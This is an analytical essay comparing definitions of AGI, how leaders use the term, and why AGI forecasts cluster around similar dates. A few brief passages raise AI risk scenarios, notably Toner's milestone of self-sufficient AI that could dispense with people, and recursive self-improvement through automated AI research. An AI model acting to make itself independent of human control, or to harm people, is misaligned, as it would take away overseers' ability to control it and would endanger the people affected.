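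| Hassabis: all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | Excellent mathematics, but DeepMind's directors say current systems fail at some basic tasks | No | New theories and art; physical skills; learning over months |
| Legg's minimal AGI: what most people can typically do | Many benchmark scores, few comparisons with ordinary people | Not shown | The full range of everyday cognitive tasks |
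| DeepMind's grid, Competent level: the median skilled adult on most tasks | Strong results in mathematics and software | Not shown | An agreed list of tasks, with skilled adults for comparison |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% in ten domains | No published score | Not shown | Each domain, especially memory across sessions |
| ARC Prize: learning everything people can, as efficiently | At or above the human baseline on nearly all game levels, with OpenAI's adapter | Yes for these games; not shown in general | Long, messy skills that involve other people |
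| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on operating software; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not shown | Most whole jobs; physical work; work with clients |
| OpenAI's newer phrase: generally smarter than humans | High scores on hard tests | None possible until someone says which humans and which tasks | The phrase gives nothing to test |
| Fridman's question: building a billion-dollar company | No known example | Not shown | A company that an AI builds by itself |
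| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence on two | Not shown | Films, novels, screenplays and most of the rest |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Builds tools and learns within a session | Yes, barely | Collaboration over months |

Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only under the least demanding definitions. This counts against Brockman's suggestion that AI was about to cross most people's AGI threshold, if those thresholds resemble the published ones. He may still be right about the general public, since many people who use the term have probably never read a definition of it.

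"Not shown" is also a weaker result under some definitions than under others. Astra would not meet Hassabis's definition if it reliably failed even one easy task. The same failure would be almost no evidence against Astra meeting the charter's definition, because a system can fail at a large minority of work and still outperform humans at most of it.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

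The right test would settle some of these disputes, but others would continue even if everyone accepted the results. Suppose Walsh finds a puzzle that eight-year-olds solve easily and Astra always gets wrong. That would settle the factual argument in his favor. Hassabis would take the result as proof that Astra is not AGI, because he requires consistency. Agüera y Arcas could accept it without changing his mind, since he never required a system to be good at everything. Brockman might not change his mind either, because a puzzle result can't contradict a "spiritual concept".

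It is unclear whether Astra's skill at learning small games carries over to unfamiliar work, whether notes can replace long-term memory over several months, and how often it makes serious mistakes without supervision. Chollet, Hendrycks and Brockman could all learn something from the answers. A company could investigate the first two questions by giving Astra and several new employees the same unfamiliar job for three months, with the same training and limits on help.

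Bach and Agüera y Arcas mostly disagree about what "general intelligence" means. Both know that language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas calls that general intelligence, but Bach does not, because people can learn from far less. No further benchmark result for Astra would resolve their disagreement, although a future model that learned from a small library might satisfy both.

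Marcus and Forrester also agree more than their verdicts suggest. Astra impressed both, and both complained that Huang had not defined AGI. Forrester thinks researchers keep moving the threshold toward superintelligence, while Marcus thinks executives are lowering it. The Nobel-caliber discovery test is an example of the first, and the short-lived billion-dollar app test of the second.

Todd had already given a practical reason for keeping the threshold high. If people hear that AGI is here and see that daily life has hardly changed, they may conclude that AGI was never very important and fail to prepare for more capable systems. This is a good reason to use the term carefully, but it doesn't affect whether Astra meets a given definition.

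### The stronger models of November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 improved on several results in the table but did not clearly change any verdicts. Because both scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, the argument that leading models learn its games as efficiently as people now depends less on the choice of harness. The test is still narrow, since it covers the same games.

The task-automation verdict is closer to changing. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for computer tasks, while neither new model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These judgments can both be right, because a model can match experts on most separate tasks and still be unable to do a job that combines them. The charter doesn't specify whether "work" means separate tasks or whole jobs, but on either reading these results don't justify a yes for most of the economy.

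Fridman's test also remains unmet, although Mollick's experiment was a small step toward it. Even if the business that Fable 5.2 set up for him earns its $20,000 a year, it will be worth a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

A stronger model has no Hendrycks score or results on the Marcus-Brundage tasks until someone tests it. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be able to do things that its predecessor could not, such as following a film or remembering a project for longer. But its scores in mathematics, games and office software don't show whether it knows when to laugh during a film.

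## Why leaders define AGI differently, and why some avoid the term

The people who judged Astra had mostly seen the same scores, but they reached different verdicts because they were measuring different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's learning efficiency, and concludes that they are three separate quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

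Leaders may define AGI by different quantities because they have different research backgrounds, need a definition for different purposes, or favor definitions that suit their companies. Any group of people might also disagree about the concept, whatever their training or interests.

### Research backgrounds

Hassabis uses the human brain as his yardstick, which fits his doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He studied memory and imagination, which are close to two abilities he finds missing from AI, learning continually and coming up with original ideas. Chollet works on generalization, or how well a system handles cases unlike those it learned from, and his definition favors systems that do this well. OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone, defines AGI by the value of the work it can do.

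Amodei and Legg fit this explanation less well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he has worked in neuroscience and biology, but its definition of advanced AI compares machines with Nobel Prize winners and does not mention the brain. His background shows only in some of the tasks he lists, such as directing experiments. Legg's training was the same for both of his definitions, yet his 2007 formula covered every environment a computer could simulate, while his minimal AGI covers what most people typically do. He and Hassabis signed the same definition in September 2026 while preferring different thresholds. A leader's background seems to influence which kind of intelligence he has in mind more than how much of it he expects from a machine.

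### What each definition is for

A definition of AGI used as a research target can be distant and vague as long as it directs researchers to what is missing, as Hassabis's does. A definition used to measure progress has to give useful results long before anyone reaches AGI. One used in a contract has to produce a verdict that both parties must accept. One that triggers a policy, such as a law requiring companies to let outsiders test an AGI before release, has to take effect before the system does harm, and on evidence a regulator can check.

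A definition of AGI made for one purpose can fail badly at another. If a law required AGI systems to be tested and used Hassabis's definition, it would exempt a system that could break into any bank but couldn't found a school of painting. With Agüera y Arcas's definition, the law would already have covered the chatbots of 2023.

OpenAI's safety framework uses a narrower trigger that doesn't depend on whether a model is AGI. Business Standard reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra is the first model to cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because it can, with little human help, discover new security flaws and use them to break into well-protected systems. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users.

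OpenAI has used several definitions under largely the same leaders, which is the best evidence that purpose matters. It used the charter's definition for its mission and the profit test for its contract. To measure progress, it used a scale of five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Altman hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. He said in January 2025 that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

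However, people also reuse definitions for purposes they don't suit. For example, the charter's definition started as an aside in a mission statement and became a contract term almost unchanged.

### What a company stands to gain

Fortune (2025) notes that AGI was part of OpenAI's founding mission and helped the company raise billions of dollars. It also cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. If so, OpenAI's interest in being able to declare AGI affected its decisions about research as well as its public statements.

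The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that several models had reached AGI in the first half of 2026 because they were now "as smart as a person". TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports his evidence, which was that AI almost always gives him better answers than the experts he could ask. He also dismissed fears that AI will replace human jobs. That view would be awkward to combine with his claim about AGI under the charter's definition, by which AGI outperforms people at most valuable work, but the two are easily compatible if AGI only has to give good answers.

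But self-interest explains leaders' definitions almost too easily, because nearly any definition suits somebody. A company can make its product look impressive by saying AGI has arrived, or give investors a reason to fund it by saying AGI is still to come. Cases in which leaders spoke against their own interest are therefore more useful as evidence.

Chollet seems to have taken a position on AGI that went against his own interest, but the example is weaker than it looks. In December 2024, o3's high score on his benchmark, ARC-AGI, led some people to ask whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. He could have announced that his benchmark had detected it. Instead he said no, because o3 still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks, Fortune (2024) reported. But people who design tests of what AI can't yet do also benefit when there is something left to test.

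In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term", and that August he said it was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). Yet OpenAI had good reason to treat the term as meaningful, because at the time its board could still limit Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring AGI.

Leaders' interests explain when they make claims about AGI better than how they define it. OpenAI published its charter more than a year before Microsoft invested, so the contract can't have shaped the charter's definition. OpenAI never declared AGI during the period when doing so could have led to a lawsuit or a panel's review. Brockman announced the "AGI era" a little over four months after the companies removed the clause.

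*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reasonably argues that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it, but is less suitable as a public standard. The paper proposes asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, which outsiders can verify the result and who may revise it. Under the original Microsoft contract, OpenAI filled the first three roles.

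### A word that also praises

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested." Suppose a country holds fair elections but censors its newspapers. Two people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares more about elections and the other about free speech. Calling a government a democracy also praises it, so neither wants to let the other decide what the word means.

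*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that AGI meets several of Gallie's conditions. Calling a system AGI credits it with an achievement that has several parts, such as breadth and learning, which people can rank differently. New systems lead people to revise the idea, and everyone involved knows that others dispute their use of the term. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another condition, that the rivals all recognize a shared example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and most definitions refer to it. But Bach wants a machine that learns much better than people, and the early AGI researchers thought the human level was arbitrary, so AGI meets this condition only partly.

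The record supports the idea's main prediction, that more evidence won't end the argument. When Microsoft researchers saw an early form of AGI in GPT-4, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

An organization with recognized authority can end such a dispute. Astronomers argued about what a planet is until the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 for a definition that excludes Pluto. Some still object, but textbooks generally follow the vote. No organization has that kind of authority over AGI. The paper proposes that public institutions should be able to contest, certify and revise the definitions they adopt from companies, rather than wait for researchers to agree.

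### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, traces the problem to the word "general". A system can be general only over some range of tasks, and how general it is depends on how much each task counts. In Majumdar's notation, the generality of a system $A$ is its expected performance,

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A; B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

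where $\tau$ is a task, $\mu$ gives the probability of each task, $\Pi$ is how well the system does on it, and $B$ is its budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tools. Without a stated $\mu$ there is nothing to calculate, so Majumdar calls claims of AGI that name no range of tasks undefined rather than false.

Quill, the invented system, averaged 73 against the median adult's 50 when the five tasks counted equally. If learning a new game counts for half of the total and the other four tasks share the rest, the same results put the adult slightly ahead, 57.5 to 56.9.

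Majumdar also argues that even tiny changes in the range of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, because a good average can hide "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which the system fails. Suppose the threshold is success on 98% of tasks and a system succeeds on 99%. If tasks from a cliff set replace 2% of the original tasks, its success rate falls to 97% and it no longer qualifies. Replacing tasks can't lower the rate by more than the share replaced, so small changes are unlikely to disqualify a system well above the threshold. Such a system is more vulnerable to tasks that look almost the same as the old ones but that it fails, like the reworded mathematics questions that Hassabis complains about.

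No computer program could correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else. This result builds on Rice's theorem, under which no program can inspect any other program and always determine whether its behavior has a given property. Testers can still gather good evidence about a particular system, just as people test spreadsheets and rely on them even though the same theorem rules out a perfect checker for whether programs add correctly.

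Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a related objection to the term. He argues that human intelligence is not general either, so "artificial general intelligence" is a bad name for a machine that matches it. Majumdar makes much the same point, noting that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and that they interpret everyday language easily only because they have adapted to a particular environment.

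Vision is a good example. If the pixels in thousands of photographs of cats and dogs were scrambled in the same way for every picture, no information would be lost, and a simple neural network that ignores which pixels are neighbors would learn to tell cats from dogs as easily as it would from the originals. A person would see only noise, because human vision depends on neighboring points usually belonging together.

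No learner could be good at everything, because learning works only where the world has some regularity. If every pattern of answers to four yes-or-no questions is equally likely, knowing three of the answers doesn't help a learner predict the fourth, which is still as likely to be yes as no.

LeCun's objection is convincing against the name but does little to weaken most of the definitions. Hassabis refers to the human brain, Chollet to the skills people can learn, and the charter to economically valuable work, so each roughly indicates a range of tasks. The objection matters more for "generally smarter than humans", which indicates no range. Because generality is relative to a range of tasks, definitions can differ this much without anyone misusing the word. The mathematics gives no reason to base that range on the brain rather than on jobs. The leaders' backgrounds and purposes better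 explain their choices.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he calls imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage and hype". In *Machines of Loving Grace* he writes about "powerful AI" instead, by which he means a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
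- It can use everything a person working remotely can, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does so more skillfully than the most capable people in the world.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
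- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, and some may specialize.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is not entirely free of hype itself.

The speed is based on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Amodei doesn't expect everything else to speed up as much, because intelligence isn't "magic fairy dust" and cells still take time to grow. If a biology project needs 100 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for cells, a system that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in 101 days. More copies could run more projects at once but couldn't shorten the wait.

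None of the main AGI definitions specifies a number of copies. Amodei's definition of powerful AI does, because his essay is about how much the world could change in five to ten years, and one brilliant biologist wouldn't change it much. But this makes his definition depend on hardware. A model with all the other properties would not qualify if it needed so much computing power that the computers used to train it could run only a thousand copies.

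The definition also compares AI to a Nobel Prize winner in intelligence, to the most capable people in the world in remote work, and to a smart employee in autonomy. A model could easily meet one of these standards years before another.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, repeats the definition almost word for word, this time as the level of AI that "raises civilizational concerns" for him. Using the same definition in an essay on benefits and one on risks makes the two easier to compare. But to illustrate the risks, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than the best scientists, statesmen and technologists who have ever lived. The definition requires superiority only in most relevant fields and doesn't mention statesmen, so someone who remembered the illustration would expect a stronger system than the one he defined.

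By September 2026 Amodei was basing his case on the speed of AI progress rather than on any capability threshold. He called that speed a warning sign "that we need to slow down" and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic's models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Slowing down and giving evaluators access make sense whether or not any model counts as powerful AI.

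### Altman's "irrelevant marketing term"

Altman, by contrast, criticizes the term but keeps using it. When the journalist Alex Heath asked him on the Sources podcast how he was feeling about AGI, Altman replied, "At best it's a very poorly defined term," and said he had been going to call it "like an irrelevant marketing term". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a repost of a Guardian article, reports the exchange. Sources' *Trailer* gives the podcast's release date as September 1, 2026, two days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

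Axios (2026) reported that Altman said at a preview of Astra for important customers that he expected it to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". In July, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he had judged AGI to be very close and GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold. He had made a similar claim in 2025, writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" in the same month that he called AGI a sloppy term.

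A person can consistently reject AGI as a yes-or-no question and still describe one ability as more AGI-like than another, much as people call a day summery without agreeing on when summer begins. But it is inconsistent to reject the question and also say that a model is near the threshold, because that assumes a threshold exists.

Altman has also said of AGI that "we never defined that", in a podcast interview quoted by Windows Central. But OpenAI defined it in its 2018 charter. It would be more accurate to say that the company never explained how to test whether a system met the definition.

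Altman has not always replaced AGI with a clearer term. In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. The singularity usually means the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and improves too fast for people to predict or control. To apply that definition, he would need to compare AI with people and set a threshold for "too fast", and he did neither. Siegler suspects that OpenAI sees no downside in using "AGI", a term that has become marketing. That would explain why the company uses the term, but not why Altman disparaged it two days before a launch.

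### Toner's milestones

Toner agrees that the term has outlived its usefulness, but her reason is that listeners take it to mean different things. One person who hears "AGI" may think of o3 with tools, another of an AI that could run civilization without people, and a third of a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general but not at human level in most ways.

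Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" to say one of two things. Some mean that AI still has a long way to go. They can say so directly or talk about superintelligence, which is also vague but still far enough away to indicate a direction. Others mean that everything will change once a certain kind of AI exists. Toner wants them to name the milestone and explain why it would matter. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to a rapid series of ever more capable systems. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy and chips, so it could dispense with people. AI that became conscious should change how people treat it.

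She also recommends that people who expect radical change use vivid milestones, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic measures because some people who have studied the question expect huge changes that economic statistics might not clearly show.

One objection to new terms is that they still require choosing which tasks count, which humans to compare against and what threshold to set. The table shows whether this holds for Amodei's term and several of those Toner discusses.

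| Term | Tasks | Comparison human | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields and all remote work | Nobel Prize winner, most capable people, smart employee | Better than the first two; millions of copies |
| Superintelligence | Most or all | Not specified | Far smarter |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Learning new things | Not specified | Equal |
| Fully automated AI research | All AI research and development | None | No human work left |
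| Self-sufficient AI | Everything it needs to keep running | None | No human help needed |
| Tenfold energy growth | None | None | Ten times as much every year |

The reply is correct about the first three. "Superintelligence" already has several definitions. Hassabis uses it for what no brain can do, Morris and colleagues use it for outperforming all humans, and Toner uses it for being far smarter than humans in most or all ways. A commenter on Toner's post said that misleading definitions were already appearing. If AI keeps improving, "superintelligence" will probably become as confusing as "AGI" is now.

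The reply is much weaker against the last three, which don't require comparing AI with a human because they describe what people no longer have to do or what happens in the world. People could still disagree about whether they apply. Suppose AI does all the work in a laboratory except approving the budget, which a person does once a month. Some would call the research fully automated and others would not, but both sides could identify the exact step they disagreed about, which people who disagree about AGI often can't do.

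The clearest milestones also tend to come last. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth intercepts roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so if energy use grew tenfold every year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in less than four years. Nobody would dispute that the milestone had arrived, but a government that waited for it before regulating AI would be far too late. It would do better to watch for automated research, even though it would then have to decide whether research still counts as automated when a person approves the budget each month.

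## Forecasts that share a date but describe different events

In September 2026 Hassabis and Legg signed the same definition of AGI, and that autumn both gave dates near 2028, but for different systems. Legg gave even odds by 2028 for minimal AGI, which only has to do what most people can. In October, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reported that Hassabis expected a system with the brain's full cognitive range within two to three years. Legg's December 2025 estimate of the gap between the two systems puts the stronger one between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Unless Legg has since shortened that estimate, his date for the system their joint definition describes is at least a year later than Hassabis's, and possibly more than five years later.

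### Who expects what, and when

Other well-known forecasts are just as hard to compare.

| Forecaster | Latest forecast | Event | Earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 (October 2026) | AGI: all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | About 2030 (May 2026); five to eight years (February 2026); five to ten (January 2026); three to five (January 2025) |
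| François Chollet | Earlier than his March date (after Astra's release in September 2026) | AGI: learning anything people can, as efficiently | 2030 or the early 2030s (March 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Perhaps as little as one to two years (January 2026) | "Powerful AI": smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | Two to three years, for a differently worded event (January 2025); perhaps as early as 2026 (October 2024) |
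| Sam Altman | Very close (July 2026) | AGI, which he calls very poorly defined | By the end of the decade (as of February 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029, from its most bullish author (August 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Later than this |

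The earliest date in Hassabis's forecasts for AGI moved from 2028 to 2031 and then to 2029 in less than two years. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was three to five years away. A year later at Davos he said five to ten years, and in February 2026 Observer (2026) reported five to eight. Around the end of May, he told an audience at Stanford "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", according to Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

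Hassabis's list of what was missing changed much less, and at Davos he told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. Marcus prefers the position Hassabis took at Davos to the one he took at Stanford, and expects no AGI this decade for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos. Hassabis also said there that AGI requires physical intelligence, but Mint's account of the October interview mentions only the cognitive range of the brain, so it is unclear whether the nearer date is for quite the same event. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

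Amodei also said "two to three years", but in January 2025. His forecast therefore falls between January 2027 and January 2028, and Hassabis's between October 2028 and October 2029. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala (2026) compares the two forecasts and warns that the definitions differ and that agreement on a number doesn't make it right. Amodei was forecasting AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", a lower standard than his own "powerful AI" or Hassabis's AGI.

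In his two essays, Amodei gives the earliest date he finds plausible for powerful AI and adds that it could take much longer. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of it by 2027 and even odds by 2035 could honestly write the same thing. An earliest plausible date is different from a median forecast, which is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. A headline that lists both as "predictions" makes it look as if this person's median is 2027 instead of 2035.

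Altman's forecasts have a date but no stated event, so nobody can say they were wrong. Elon Musk's forecasts have the same problem. In 2026 he wrote that AI will "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) notes that it isn't clear what beating a field means. In 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026 or 2027.

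The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its events much more carefully and mostly avoids the term AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as existing when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. An earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", concerns only software. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), it is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

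Both milestones compare AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could pass either one without laying anyone off, because people and AI working together may still do better than AI alone. Outsiders might not notice that the company had passed it. A Superhuman AI Researcher also only has to be able to do AI research, so one could arrive in 2027 without meeting the definitions of AGI given by Hassabis, Chollet or OpenAI's charter.

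### What equal odds imply

Suppose a forecaster gives event A and event B each a 50% chance of happening by 2030. We can't infer from those two numbers how likely B is if A happens.

Picture 100 equally likely futures. A happens by 2030 in 50 of them, and so does B. If they are the same 50, then B is certain whenever A happens. If B happens only in the other 50, then A rules B out. If the events have nothing to do with each other, they coincide in about 25 futures, and B has a 50% chance given A. In general,

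$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

and the two separate probabilities only limit the overlap:

$$\max\big(0,\ P(A) + P(B) - 1\big) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\big(P(A),\ P(B)\big)$$

If a forecaster gives events A and B a 50% chance each of happening by the same date, the chance that both happen by then can be anything from 0 to 50%, so the chance of B given A can be anything from 0 to 100%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that both happen by then is at least 80%, and the chance of B given A is at least about 89%. We can therefore infer more from equal dates about how two events are connected when the forecaster is nearly certain of both, which is rarely the case with AGI.

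Something near the zero case is possible. Let A be AI that outperforms people at most paid work and B be AI that learns as efficiently as people. If companies can automate one occupation after another with enormous amounts of training, they may have little reason to pay for research into more efficient learning. Achieving A would then make B less likely by 2030.

Some definitions of AGI require everything that others do, and more. A system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain (full AGI) can also do what most people can do (minimal AGI), so full AGI cannot arrive before minimal AGI. Anyone who gives both a 50% chance by 2030 must be certain that if minimal AGI arrives by then, full AGI will too.

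The AI Futures Project comes fairly close to making a claim of this kind. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably beat them at AI research. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is, say, 70%, and the chance of the broader system is 50%, then the broader system also arrives by that date in five out of seven cases where the Superhuman AI Researcher does.

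### Why the dates cluster

Many forecasters have read the same evidence. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

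Five days later the AI Futures Project published its new dates and named the METR report as the biggest reason for them. The speedup had surprised its members, because in August even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of one this large by November. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Several other forecasters moved their dates that month. But if ten people move to 2027 after reading one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in this one as proprietary. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones also describes the people who make these forecasts as a small world, in which two of the most prominent are married to each other.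 If METR has overestimated the speedup, many of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

Wide uncertainty also makes forecasts look alike. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, which would cut 24 months of work at the old pace to anywhere from 18 months to eight. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, and their central estimates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of its arrival in 2027 at "under 50%", but not far under. That contradicts the project's "likely", yet the two views could be as close as 45% and 55%. Conversely, people with very different expectations can both accept 2030, because "three to five years" and "five to ten years" both include five.

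Forecasts also share the date 2030 partly because it is a round number and "the end of the decade" is a natural phrase. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that forecasters used to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, although the evidence comes from a small dataset. "Two to three years" may be becoming the new habitual answer.

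Forecasters also describe their forecasts by comparing them with other people's. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster described his medians by whether they were closer to Lifland's or to those of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. After checking his numbers, he corrected himself to say that he was close to Lifland on both milestones, but a little earlier on automated coding and a little later on AI that beats top experts. A single overall "timeline" would have hidden these opposite differences.

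For forecasters who expect AI to improve itself, the choice of event hardly affects the date. They argue that once AI can do AI research, it will build better AI, which will build better AI still, and AI will pass every other threshold soon afterwards. In the *AI 2027* scenario, full automation of coding and superintelligence arrive within the same year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would delay that sequence from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%.

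Economists often give more weight to the delays. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first time a capability exists, its use in ordinary products and work, and its measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the delay may be far shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

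Finally, fast progress pushes dates together even when people disagree about the threshold. Imagine a scale of ability on which one person's AGI lies 7 points above another's. The time between them is

$$\text{years apart} = \frac{\text{points apart}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

If the best systems gain 14 points a year, they cross the two thresholds half a year apart. At 3.5 points a year, they cross them two years apart. The two people disagree just as much about what AGI is in both cases, but in the fast case their dates are close enough that a journalist could reasonably round both to the same year.

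### Abilities that may not share a scale

That calculation works only if both thresholds lie on one scale, and learning efficiency and the automation of work may not. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 gave Chollet good reason to move his date, since his own foundation made the games. But two months later, Astra's successor still didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A forecaster who cares about jobs could have seen the same ARC results and moved their date much less.

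The AI Futures Project had a similar difficulty in choosing what to extrapolate. Its model used to rely on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, specifically the part of the speedup above 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the milestone requires 5 times, the excess has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings. At one doubling every six months, the milestone is 18 months away. This measure is closer to the event they want to predict, but the forecast still depends on a guess about what speedup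 the event requires.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the familiar projections greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that a computer can grade, while actual jobs are messier. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI, and finds that from June to October 2026, the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

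Naam's analysis and METR's report on Anthropic could both be right. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, and METR estimated how quickly test scores were rising rather than how long a piece of office work AI could finish. If both are right, AI will keep reaching thresholds for test performance early and thresholds for doing a whole job late, and the half-year gap in the example above will not apply to those thresholds.

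### The survey that gave one event two dates

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and give different dates for nearly the same event. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

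The order is strange because an occupation such as surgery is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, it seems they can also do every occupation, so a consistent forecaster should give full automation the same date or an earlier one. The survey put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

The differences in the questions' wording don't explain the 69-year gap. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Both questions specified machines that are better and cheaper than human workers, and excluded jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

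A more likely explanation is that the respondents were picturing different things. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to estimate when particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and to name one they expected to be among the last. "All occupations" would then make them think of the job that seemed hardest to automate. "Every task" is at least as demanding, but nothing prompted people to imagine the hardest task. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one writer suspects that the experts weren't thinking very carefully, and adds that some may have had in mind jobs for which customers strongly prefer a person. The instructions told respondents to ignore such preferences, but some may not have done so.

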